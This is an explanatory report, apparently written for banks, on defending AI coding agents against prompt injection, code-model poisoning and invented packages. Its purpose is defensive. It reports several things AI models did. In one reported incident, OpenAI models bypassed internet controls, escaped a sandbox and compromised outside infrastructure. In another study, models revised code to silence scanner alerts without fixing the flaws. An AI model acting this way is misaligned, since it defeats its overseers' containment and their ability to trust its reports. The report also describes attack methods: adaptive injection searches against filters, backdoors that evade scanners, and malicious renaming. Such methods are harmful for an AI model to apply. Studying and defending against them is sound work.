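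Their automated attacks repeatedly propose some text, score how well it works, then keep and revise the most promising attempts. One version uses the target model's internal calculations to choose better words. Another trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. A third has a language model rewrite earlier attempts based on their results. Human attackers followed the same steps by hand.

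The table gives the highest success rates the automated attacks achieved. The rates for the four filters are from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model.

| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, over 95%; Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
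| Separate filters | PromptGuard, 94%; Protect AI, 90%; Model Armor, 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Hidden tests that injected text should disturb | Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case; MELON, 95% |

Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked, and 76% without that knowledge. Altered wording has now beaten Model Armor, a commercial filter, as well as the free ones. Many of the successful texts weren't obviously harmful, so a detector could have caught them only by also flagging a lot more harmless text. The merchant's polite paragraph is hard to catch for the same reason.

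The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario. The best participant succeeded in 75%. A bank that tests only with automated tools would therefore miss some attacks that people can find.

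The test conditions favoured the attackers. The search received the detector's score and verdict after each try, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Most of the tasks came from AgentDojo, so the exact rates may not apply to coding agents. But the review by Maloyan and Namiot found a similar weakness in coding assistants, where most defences stopped fewer than half of adaptive attacks.

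*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that leaked nothing, over 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before releasing it. This is good evidence for searching outgoing text for secrets, but weaker evidence about detecting injections.

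### Whether a filter is still worth having

People who defend filters can accept all of this and still argue that a filter stops common attacks cheaply, makes attackers work harder and alerts the bank to attempted attacks. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can block some unsophisticated attacks, and they call filters useful but limited. Their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro also quantify the costs.

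| Filter | Tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Median tries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The evidence for the claim about common attacks is mixed. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it in place. PromptGuard had almost no effect on task completion but stopped very few attacks.

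A filter also adds less when the model already resists common attacks. GPT-5 Mini withstood the same fixed attack with no filter. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 real attacks against five models from 2026. Four obeyed none of them, and the fifth, a small and fast model, obeyed eight. Small models are a natural choice for agents that run on every new issue or pull request, so a filter probably helps those agents most.

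When Nakibly and Babo removed hidden comments from the text, even the small model stopped following the instructions in them. Removing hidden comments is a simple rule with no threshold to set, but it would also delete the hidden notes that some projects include for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing only hidden comments written by outsiders. The example bank can do this with the source labels its filter already attaches.

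The filters raised the median number of tries an attacker needed from 13 to between 21 and 46, a small difference for an automated attack. But an outsider who emails the bank's support address sees neither the filter's score nor the agent's response. He could practice on his own copy of the filter, since open detectors are free and commercial ones are on sale, but he would have to guess which filter and agent the bank uses. Nasr and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tailors the text without feedback, so it is unknown how much the lack of feedback protects a bank.

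The case for alerts is stronger, provided the threshold keeps them few enough to read. In the contest's PromptGuard challenge, between 1% and 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. A real attacker who has to experiment would probably make many failed attempts, and the filter needs to flag only one to start an investigation. One attacker in the GitHub study filed the same request twice, disguising the characters the second time to get past filters.

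An alert also gives someone a reason to delete the text. When Nakibly and Babo checked GitHub again in November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still there, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Any agent that opened those issues could still read the attack.

Critics of filters would rather control what an agent can do than judge what it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) agrees but notes that these newer controls, like filters, have mostly been tested against fixed attacks. The example bank should run a filter wherever it blocks few legitimate tasks and adds little reviewing time, and design its other controls as if the filter were switched off.

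### Choosing a threshold for each route

The filter's source labels let the bank set a separate threshold for each route on its map, as follows.

1. Run the filter in log-only mode for two weeks and record every score.
2. Decide how many flags a day the route can bear, then read the threshold off the scores. If the limit is 50, the threshold is the fiftieth-highest score on a typical day. This works because nearly all the items are harmless. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate from 100 harmless queries, but a sample of that size can't establish a rate of 0.01%, at which the bank would expect one false alarm in 10,000 items.
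3. Plant the bank's own test attacks, in the format that route normally carries, and count how many score above the threshold. Include attacks that testers have revised after seeing the filter's response.
4. Compare the cost of nearby thresholds. In the earlier example, the looser setting catches 1.5 more attacks a day and raises about 2,450 more false alarms, or roughly 1,630 for each extra attack caught. At five minutes each, that is 136 hours of reviewing.
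5. Match the response to the score and to the possible damage. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Tackle Major AI Security Threat*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, says confidence levels help decide whether his company intervenes automatically or sends a case to a person. A bank can do the same with two thresholds, blocking above the higher one and asking a reviewer to check anything in between.

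The time lost to false alarms in step 4 depends heavily on what the filter does with a flagged item. If it strips a paragraph from a ticket and leaves a notice that takes a developer ten seconds to read, 1,630 false alarms take about four and a half hours instead of 136. A bank can therefore set a much looser threshold for tickets than for anything that needs a reviewer.

The next table applies this to the example bank, again with invented figures.

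| Route | Items per day | False-positive rate allowed | Response to a flag | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets, error reports and firewall logs | 20,000 | 0.5% | Strip the passage and leave a notice; review a tenth of the cases | 10 |
| Pull requests read by the review agent | 5,000 | 0.2% | Stop the agent until a person has checked | 10 |
| Instruction and configuration files | 1,000 | Not applicable | Hold every new or changed file for approval, whatever its score | 10 |
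| Library code, web pages and documentation | 474,000 | 0.005% | Send an alert | 24 |

The 54 daily reviews take about four and a half hours, almost the same time as under the single strict threshold, but more of that time goes to text that outsiders can easily write. The GitHub study gives some support for this focus, since 39 of its 43 attacks were in issues. Instruction files have no threshold because detectors do so badly on them and because few change each day.

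The low rate for library code means the filter will miss many attacks there. The bank accepts this because a lower threshold would produce thousands of alerts. In a repository whose code moves money, the bank could lower the threshold only for newly added libraries, which are few enough to review.

### Measuring again after a change

A filter's error rates can change even when its threshold stays the same. The supplier may update the detector, as Google did with Model Armor in September 2026. The bank may connect a new tool server or change how tool results are formatted. Liu found that the detector Sheltron wrongly flagged 85.6% of harmless customer-service records when he labelled their source as "other", and 4.4% when he labelled them as tool results.

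Hidden notes from projects to their own agents became about five times as common among new GitHub issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. Of the items that Nakibly and Babo's second model wrongly labelled as attacks, 101 were notes of this kind. A filter that makes the same mistake would raise more false alarms as the practice spreads.

The bank should keep a fixed sample of harmless items from each route and its own collection of attacks. When the filter changes, the bank runs the old and new versions on both sets. A score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in the new version, so the bank first sets the new version's threshold to give the same number of false alarms as before, then compares how many attacks each version catches. If the new version catches fewer, the bank can keep the old one where the supplier allows it, or accept more alerts until there is a fix.

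The bank should keep its attack collection private, because a detector trained on it would do well in the test without being any better at catching new attacks. Whenever an attack gets past the filter, in testing or in real use, the bank should also add it to the collection along with a few reworded versions.

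## Limiting the damage a misled assistant can do

The example bank has to assume that some planted text will get past its filter and that an agent will sometimes follow it. The damage then depends on what the agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. An editor agent with all of a developer's permissions falls far short of this standard, but the bank can get closer by removing permissions.

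### Breaking the combination

The paragraph in the merchant's email could be used to steal passwords only because one session combined an outsider's text, a file of passwords and an internet connection. Meta's Rule of Two is meant to prevent this kind of combination. Removing either the passwords or the connection would have stopped the theft.

Sabotaging a bank's code takes less access than stealing its data. An attacker who uses planted text to make the agent weaken a payment check needs neither a password nor a way to send data out, because the bank's own pipeline carries the change into production. The agent has to write code to be useful, so the bank has to control what happens to that code afterwards.

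Permissions can also change during a session. Once the filter's source labels show that a merchant's ticket has entered the context, the agent's software could block web requests and access to other systems. A developer who needed either would have to start a new session without the ticket, which is a minor inconvenience.

### Limits on the editor agent

An agent that runs under a developer's account can read every key the developer has saved. The first step toward least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its work requires, is to give the agent a separate account. The bank can issue this account a key that gives access to only one repository and expires after, say, fifteen minutes. Expiry stops an attacker from using a stolen key later, but it doesn't stop a command that uses the key immediately, so the narrow scope probably matters more. It is safer still if the agent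 never holds the key and a separate program adds it to approved requests. Some long test runs will outlast their keys, and the bank will have to rework older systems that accept only permanent passwords.

By default, the agent should be able to read tickets and logs but write only to its own working copy of the code. The developer then posts comments and submits the change herself. The bank has to check that its "read-only" tools really are read-only. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the standard `find` command, which searches for files, can also run a program on each one it finds. They suggest replacing such commands with simpler versions made for agents. A web request that only fetches a page can also leak data, because the address can contain a password.

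Network restrictions close most of those ways out. The agent can reach only a short list of addresses, such as the model service, the bank's source-code server and an internal copy of approved libraries. It can no longer look up an unfamiliar error online, and developers have to wait for someone to add a new library to the internal copy. Stolen data can still leave through a permitted address, as Guan showed when he got information out of Copilot through GitHub. So the bank should also restrict what the agent can write to each address, for instance by letting it push code only to the bank's own private repositories.

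A sandbox combines several of these limits. The agent works in an isolated environment that contains the repository and the tools for the task, but not the developer's personal files, browser sessions or saved keys. The bank deletes the environment afterwards, along with any settings the agent changed because of planted text. Some tests will fail because they need a database or an internal service, and every connection the bank adds to make them work weakens the isolation. A sandbox also offers no protection once code leaves it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could write a harmful web request into the program instead of sending it. The request would then run later, on a developer's machine or in production.

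The bank can keep a list of approved versions of tool servers and plugins and install them from its own copies, after checking that each copy matches the version its staff reviewed (the check missing in Plugin4Shell). It also has to turn off background updates, which could otherwise replace an approved version with an unreviewed one. This is less convenient and carries a security risk of its own, because fixes no longer arrive automatically and someone must review and release them quickly.

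Instruction files need protection that doesn't depend on the model. The operating system can give the agent's account read-only access to its instruction files, settings, hooks and list of tool servers, and the agent's software can be set to load them only from a reviewed source. Developers often adjust these files as they learn what guidance works, so they will notice the wait for a review.

Not every team needs the strictest controls. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) suggests balancing controls for all users of a coding tool against restrictions for high-risk uses only. At the example bank, all 2,000 developers could have the sandbox and the locked settings, while only those working in the payments repository would lose access to outside documentation.

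### Which actions need a person's approval

Human approval, seemingly the simplest limit, fails most easily when overused. If each developer gives the agent four tasks a day, each task takes a dozen actions, and every action needs approval, each developer faces 48 requests a day, or 96,000 across the bank. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, which makes the approval step itself a risk. The rarity of refusals in Anthropic's figures may be a sign of the same problem.

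The sandbox lets the bank ask developers for approval much less often. Inside it, the agent can read, edit and run tests freely, because mistakes there do little damage. The bank then requires a person's approval for only a few actions, such as adding a library, contacting a new address, changing a database's structure or submitting code to the payments repository. If one task in four includes such an action, the total falls to 2,000 requests a day, or one per developer, who can reasonably spend a minute on it.

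IMDA, the Singapore government agency for digital industries, lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk. Reversibility is also a good test for the list of named actions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose three levels along these lines. An agent may read open data after a basic check. It needs a quick confirmation to change something in the user's own environment based on untrusted data, and stronger approval for anything irreversible or externally visible. Tallam and Miller didn't test this proposal on coding agents.

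Even an attentive developer can approve something harmful, because the harm may not be visible in the request. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a hijacked agent adds a line of code that requires a malicious package and leaves the developer to install it when the program fails to build. A request to add a library should therefore show who publishes it, how old it is and which text led the agent to choose it.

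Approval prompts and isolation can also fail technically. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Wiz Research found a flaw in the approval prompts of six major coding assistants, which three of the suppliers had fixed by July 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment the same month. No single limit is enough, and the limits should not share a weakness. If the network list is a setting inside the sandbox, an agent that escapes the sandbox also escapes the list. A separate proxy would still enforce the list after an escape.

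### Redesigning the review agent

The review agent has no developer to ask, and every command it runs can read any secret in its job's environment. If the job holds the key for releasing software, one successful injection in a comment could make the agent publish a release. Instructing the agent never to use the key would not reliably prevent this.

A sensible rule is to give a job only the credentials that the bank would be willing to give to anyone who can start the job or write its input. At the example bank, that includes people who write library release notes. The rule also has to cover shared storage, because Cline's attacker probably used a build cache to get from a harmless job to a privileged one.

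The bank can split the present job into separate ones.

1. The reading job runs the agent in a new sandbox with a read-only copy of the change. It can reach only the model service, through the bank's gateway, and it holds no other credentials. It loads its instruction files from the main branch, so a pull request can't rewrite them, and it never runs the submitted code. It produces a list of findings in a fixed format: file, line, type of problem and a short explanation.
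2. The posting job is an ordinary program without a language model. It rejects findings in the wrong format, removes links, searches the text for secrets and posts the rest as comments. Its credential permits comments on that one pull request and expires within minutes.
3. The test job builds and tests the change in another sandbox, without secrets. It can't write to any cache that the release job uses.
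4. The release job starts only after a person has approved the change and the bank has merged it. It runs on separate machines, builds the software again from source and receives a short-lived release key when a named employee confirms the release. No agent runs in this job.

These restrictions make the review less capable, because the agent can't run the code to test a suspicion and a developer has to apply any correction it suggests. Builds also take longer without the shared cache. These drawbacks seem acceptable in a payments repository, though a team that relies on the agent to repair failed builds overnight would miss that ability.

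Planted text can still make the agent overlook a flaw or praise a bad change, so the agent's verdict should never count towards the approvals a change needs before the bank merges it.

### Separating the plan from the data

The limits described so far apply to an ordinary agent, in which one model both reads the untrusted text and chooses the next action. Some researchers would change the agent itself so that outside text cannot influence its choice of actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to do this. They consider only the dual LLM pattern for a software engineering agent, so the coding uses in the last column are suggestions for the example bank.

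| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do | Possible coding use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Mislead the choice, if it is in the user's own request | Starting one of several standard test runs |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of a message | A routine library update |
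| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer for its own document wrong | Sorting bug reports |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Change a value that the second model extracts | Reading a merchant's ticket |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses other models to process outside text | Change the data the program handles | Collecting logs for a list of failed transfers |
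| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context once the model has acted on it | Influence the step before the removal | Turning a pasted error message into a log search |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It combines the dual LLM pattern with labels on every piece of data. Suppose a developer asks the assistant to find the log of the failed transfer named in a ticket and send it to the merchant's account manager.

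1. A privileged model reads only the developer's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the ticket, extract the transfer number, fetch the log, look up the account manager, send the log.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and extracts the transfer number. The privileged model never reads the ticket, so a paragraph in it can't add a step to the program.
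3. The interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers. The transfer number came from an outsider. Only bank staff may read the log.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with a policy. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the ticket, planted text could have replaced it with the attacker's, and the policy would have stopped the log from going there.

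The labels are necessary because isolating the planner doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data in a correctly chosen tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Some harm is still possible here too, since the ticket could name the wrong transfer and the account manager would then receive the wrong log.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate at 67%. That figure alone doesn't show how many tasks are lost to the defense, because completion rates for undefended models vary so much on this benchmark. Tallam and Miller also report that the design roughly doubles the number of model calls and requires a policy for every tool, which is hard to maintain for hundreds of tools. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it would not protect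 a developer who pastes in an attacker's snippet. It can also leak information indirectly, for example through how long a step takes.

AgentDojo contains no software development tasks, and these designs suit coding work poorly. To repair the overnight run, the agent has to read source files and error messages and choose its next step based on what it finds. A plan written before it had read any of them could contain little more than an instruction to find and fix the fault.

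The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer for a coding agent lets it learn about outside code only through a strictly formatted description of the code's functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. A prompt injection would be unlikely to survive conversion to this format, but the agent would also lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. They doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable safety guarantees with current models and recommend building agents for specific applications.

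The example bank could use a partial version, because its developers distrust only some of what the agent reads. The ticket came from an outsider, but two colleagues reviewed most of the payments code. A quarantined model could reduce the ticket to a few fixed fields, such as the transfer number, the time, the error code and which fields were empty. The editor agent would receive only those fields and work on the reviewed code in the usual way. This would remove the polite paragraph along with any useful detail the merchant had put in his own words, though a developer who needs that detail can read the ticket herself.

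### What banks have changed since July 2026

An incident with no outside attacker prompted banks to tighten their limits on agents. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, exploited software vulnerabilities to enter outside systems, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. This account comes from Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters story of 23 November based largely on unnamed sources. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions.

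Most of the same limits apply to this incident, even though it was not a prompt injection, because an agent can't use a credential it lacks or a connection that is blocked, whatever the reason for its misbehavior. The incident also shows that a capable model may look for faults in its sandbox, which ordinary test software would never do.

According to the same story, several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to check whether their systems had similar weaknesses. Banks are restricting agents' credentials, separating agents from critical systems and keeping test environments apart from daily operations. One source said they also limit how long agents can run. A time limit would reduce the number of attempts a coding agent could make in one session because of planted text, but it would also cut off some long, legitimate repairs.

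Banks are also moving passwords, activity records and security controls out of agents' reach, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did. The records should show which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it. An agent that uses a developer's credentials would make those records unreliable, and banks are studying how to detect this.

Supervisors had asked in June and October about shutting agents down, which is harder than cutting one connection because an agent may have started other processes. The banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify those processes, which at the example bank could include a test server that keeps running after the developer closes her editor. Because stopping an agent can interrupt the work that depends on it, banks are also testing backups for functions such as loan processing and fraud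 detection. The equivalent for developers would be an exercise in which the payments team releases an urgent fix without any agent.

The story concerns agents that banks build themselves and doesn't mention coding assistants. A bank could therefore tighten all of these controls and still let a purchased editor agent run with a developer's full access.

An example closer to software development is CodeBuddy, the in-house coding assistant at the Singapore bank DBS. Its safeguards include human oversight, strict data controls and phased deployment, according to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*. DBS says data professionals use it for coding, exploratory analysis and model development. Computer Weekly's *DBS rewires operating models for AI reasoning era* (2026) describes it as partly agentic and reports the bank's claim that it saves them up to 20%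 of their time on certain coding tasks. The claim suggests that a tool can remain useful under controls of this kind, but it is not evidence that the controls would stop an attack.

### Singapore's checkpoint for agent actions

On 3 July 2026, MAS, with financial institutions and technology companies, published a white paper describing a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) summarises the four components of the framework, which is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Agent identity confirms that the agent is on the institution's register, a controls repository holds the rules, a disposition engine applies them to the proposed action, and an audit log keeps a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

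The engine can deny an action, send it to a person, carry it out automatically, or let it proceed while flagging it for monitoring. This last outcome, called "observe", helps reduce approval fatigue because a bank does not have to interrupt someone whenever an action is slightly unusual.

SAFR's published uses are in payments, wealth management and client engagement, but the example bank could build the same checkpoint into the hooks and tool-server proxy that run its filter. If the editor agent proposed uploading a configuration file, the engine would confirm that the agent is registered, find that its rules forbid sending files outside the bank, and deny the upload. The engine would automatically allow the agent to read a source file, but would refer a proposed new library to the developer. It might allow an unusually large search of the codebase while monitoring it.

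Each proposal in SAFR comes with a record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. A misled agent would probably give a plausible reason, because the planted text can supply one. The bank should therefore base its rules on the action, the destination and the source of the data, and keep the stated reason for investigators to review. Like a hook, the checkpoint cannot inspect the steps inside a script, so the sandbox and the network list still have to contain them.

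Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. A bank in Singapore can adopt it as a design, but its obligations come from other sources, including the MAS guidelines of October 2026.

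## Checking generated code for planted weaknesses and false packages

A checkpoint can stop an agent from uploading a file, but it would normally let the agent edit the payments code, because that is the agent's job. Some attacks exploit this by leaving a weakness in the code or making it depend on a malicious package. The text that causes the damage may contain no instruction for a prompt filter to find.

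### Weaknesses planted in training data

Code models learn from public code, which anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, an attacker publishes examples that teach a model to suggest insecure code in certain situations and behave normally otherwise. Researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor and whatever sets it off a trigger.

The earliest attacks left insecure code exposed in the training data, where a scanner could find it. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, hid the code in comments, which scanners usually skip. A second version of their attack also left out the most suspicious word and trained the model to fill the gap with a word from elsewhere in the developer's file. They poisoned 0.2% of the data used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and tested four kinds of weakness. On a small model with 350 million parameters, at least one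 of ten suggestions was insecure for 41% of relevant prompts with the first version and 20% with the second.

A scanner could still catch the insecure line once the model had suggested it. In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CodeBreaker, an attack that uses GPT-4 to rewrite the insecure code, without changing what it does, until scanners stop flagging it. They report that both the training examples and the resulting suggestions evaded five static analysers, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acting as reviewers.

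*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The result concerns backdoors in general, so it doesn't establish how many documents it would take to make a model write subtly flawed payments code.

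A bank can't inspect the training data of a commercial model, so it has to rely on the supplier. Downloading an open model gives the bank more control, but it also gives an attacker a simpler route: poisoning a good model and publishing the result. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) did this to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as an experiment, using a code-formatting style as the trigger. Many teams format their code automatically, so the trigger would be in every file without the attacker doing anything further.

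On real scripts with the trigger formatting, the poisoned model failed to validate input properly in 91% of its completions, compared with 6% on unformatted scripts. SQL injection was harder to plant, at 35%. Telling the model to write secure code made almost no difference. Poisoning lowered its score on a standard programming test only from 85% to 80%, a drop a bank could easily overlook. Tran and colleagues used the scanner CodeQL to decide which completions were vulnerable, so a bank that ran CodeQL with the same rules would have caught every completion they counted as a successful attack, unless the attacker had also disguised the code as CodeBreaker does. The example bank should take open models only from their original publishers and scan the code the models generate.

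### Changing what the model reads

Other attacks alter the model's context rather than the model itself. In *XOXO* (2025), Štorek, Gupta and colleagues renamed variables in code shared by several developers. The program behaves the same, and a reviewer would take the change for routine cleanup, but the new names can change what the model suggests to the next developer. In a demonstration against GitHub Copilot, renaming one setting made Copilot write a database query vulnerable to SQL injection where it had previously written a safe one. GitHub has since fixed that case.

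Štorek and colleagues automated the search for harmful names and tried it on eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where a model had originally written secure code, the attack got it to write working but vulnerable code in 52% of cases on average. In the cases the researchers examined closely, the vulnerable code looked reasonable but lacked a check that the secure version had. Each attack took thousands of queries. The attacker also needs permission to change the shared code and has to guess what a colleague will ask the assistant to do, so at a bank the likely attacker is a malicious employee or contractor.

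*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler et al., 2024) describes INSEC, an attack that inserts a short comment above the line the model is about to complete. INSEC tries many comments and keeps those that produce the most insecure code. Across 16 weakness types and five programming languages, it raised the share of insecure completions by about 50 percentage points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the share rose from 22% to 73%, at a cost of less than $6 per weakness. The attack also worked on Copilot.

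The comments are mostly jumbles of words, code and symbols that people can't interpret. A filter trained on persuasive sentences could well miss them, though a gateway might detect the same odd string repeated across requests. The attacker has to control the assistant's input, for instance through a malicious editor plugin, so the bank's list of approved plugins is the first defence. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates may not hold for current models.

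### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malware under one of them on a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The next developer or agent to follow the recommendation installs the malware. This attack, known as slopsquatting, doesn't require the attacker to plant any text or contact the bank.

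Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and the open models 21.7%, and that together they produced 205,474 different false names. In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries.

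| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no longer an outlier, but the best of the five does no better than the best model of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package using one of those names could reach customers of several suppliers. Within about six months, someone had registered real packages under 25 of the 2,282 false names in the study, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed as malicious.

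Churilov, an independent researcher, corrected earlier versions of his paper mainly because they had counted some correct import statements as invented packages. The correction lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. He tested models that answered from memory, whereas an agent may be able to look a package up. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that supplying models with retrieved information reduced the average rate of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%, which is still high.

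Models are especially unreliable when the question itself contains a false package name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated a non-existent npm package as real when asked about it. One answer included an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. Another model attributed a different non-existent package to Microsoft, which would give a developer less reason to check. An outsider could exploit this by recommending a false package in a support ticket.

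The example bank's 2,000 developers give their agents about 8,000 tasks a day. If one task in ten produces a new package name and 4% of those names are false, the agents will try to install packages under 32 false names a day. Nearly all of these installations will fail, but at the registration rate Churilov found, about one every three days would succeed. Not every package registered under such a name is malicious.

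### A payments change that skips the limit check

Suppose the merchant politely asks the bank, in a ticket, to let transfers with an empty reference go straight through. The agent makes this change to the overnight run, shown here in simplified form.

```
for transfer in overnight_batch:
    if not transfer.reference:        # new
        send(transfer)                # new
        continue                      # new
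    check_reference(transfer)
    check_daily_limit(transfer)
    send(transfer)
```

The original code failed at `check_reference` when the field was empty. The three new lines avoid that step, but they also skip `check_daily_limit`. If a customer with a daily limit of $10,000 has already sent $9,000, another $5,000 will now go out as long as the reference is blank. An agent could make the same mistake without any attacker, and the bank needs to catch it either way. The bank runs five checks, in order from the one that takes the fewest resources to the one that takes the most.

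### Secret scanning and static analysis

The first check searches the new code for secrets, using the same methods as the outgoing prompt filter. An agent may copy a working key into a test to make the test pass. The check should run before the code enters the repository, because deleting the key later leaves a copy in the history, and the bank then has to replace the key. The payments change contains no secrets, so it passes.

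The next check is static analysis. Simple scanners look for insecure patterns, such as a query assembled from a user's input, while more advanced ones trace data through the program. Published results vary widely. CodeShield, the code scanner in LlamaFirewall, covers seven languages and more than 50 weakness types. To test it, Meta hand-labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) gives its precision as 96% and its recall, or detection rate, as 79%. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that a first pass takes about 60 milliseconds and a closer look at anything suspicious takes about 300.

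*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) reports far worse results for Semgrep and Bandit, two widely used scanners. The researchers compared the scanners' alerts with separate evidence of whether each program was secure. The table gives the results for working Python programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models they tested.

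| Test set | How the study judged security | Programs that were insecure | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | Attacks on the running application | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | A language model as judge | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

On BaxBench, applications that the scanners flagged were no more likely to be exploitable than others. The scanners' high detection rate on RiskyPy is misleading because the benchmark's designers chose tasks whose typical solutions trigger them, and they flagged about 90% of the working programs, whether safe or not.

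The results don't show that CodeShield is better, because nobody ran the tools on the same code. CodeShield's figures come from its developer, which used its own test cases, while many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern for a scanner to match. More advanced scanners also have coverage gaps. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that CodeQL had rules for only some of the weakness types the paper set out to study.

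The payments change passes this check too. It contains no dangerous function or unsafe query, and as Lunghi and colleagues point out, pattern rules can't detect flaws in business logic. The bank could write a rule that every path to `send` must first call `check_daily_limit`. That would catch the change, but only if someone had thought of limits in advance. A better solution is to move the limit check inside `send`, where no caller can skip it.

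Many teams let the agent correct its code until the scanner raises no alerts. Lunghi and colleagues found that this can hide a problem without fixing it. On RiskyPy, feeding alerts back to the models significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but significantly improved actual security in only two. In 79 of 83 cases on BaxBench, the models followed a wrong alert and removed a network setting that the task required. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence of security if the agent has revised its code to pass it, and the bank should keep the original alerts for the reviewer.

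### Dependency rules and an internal registry

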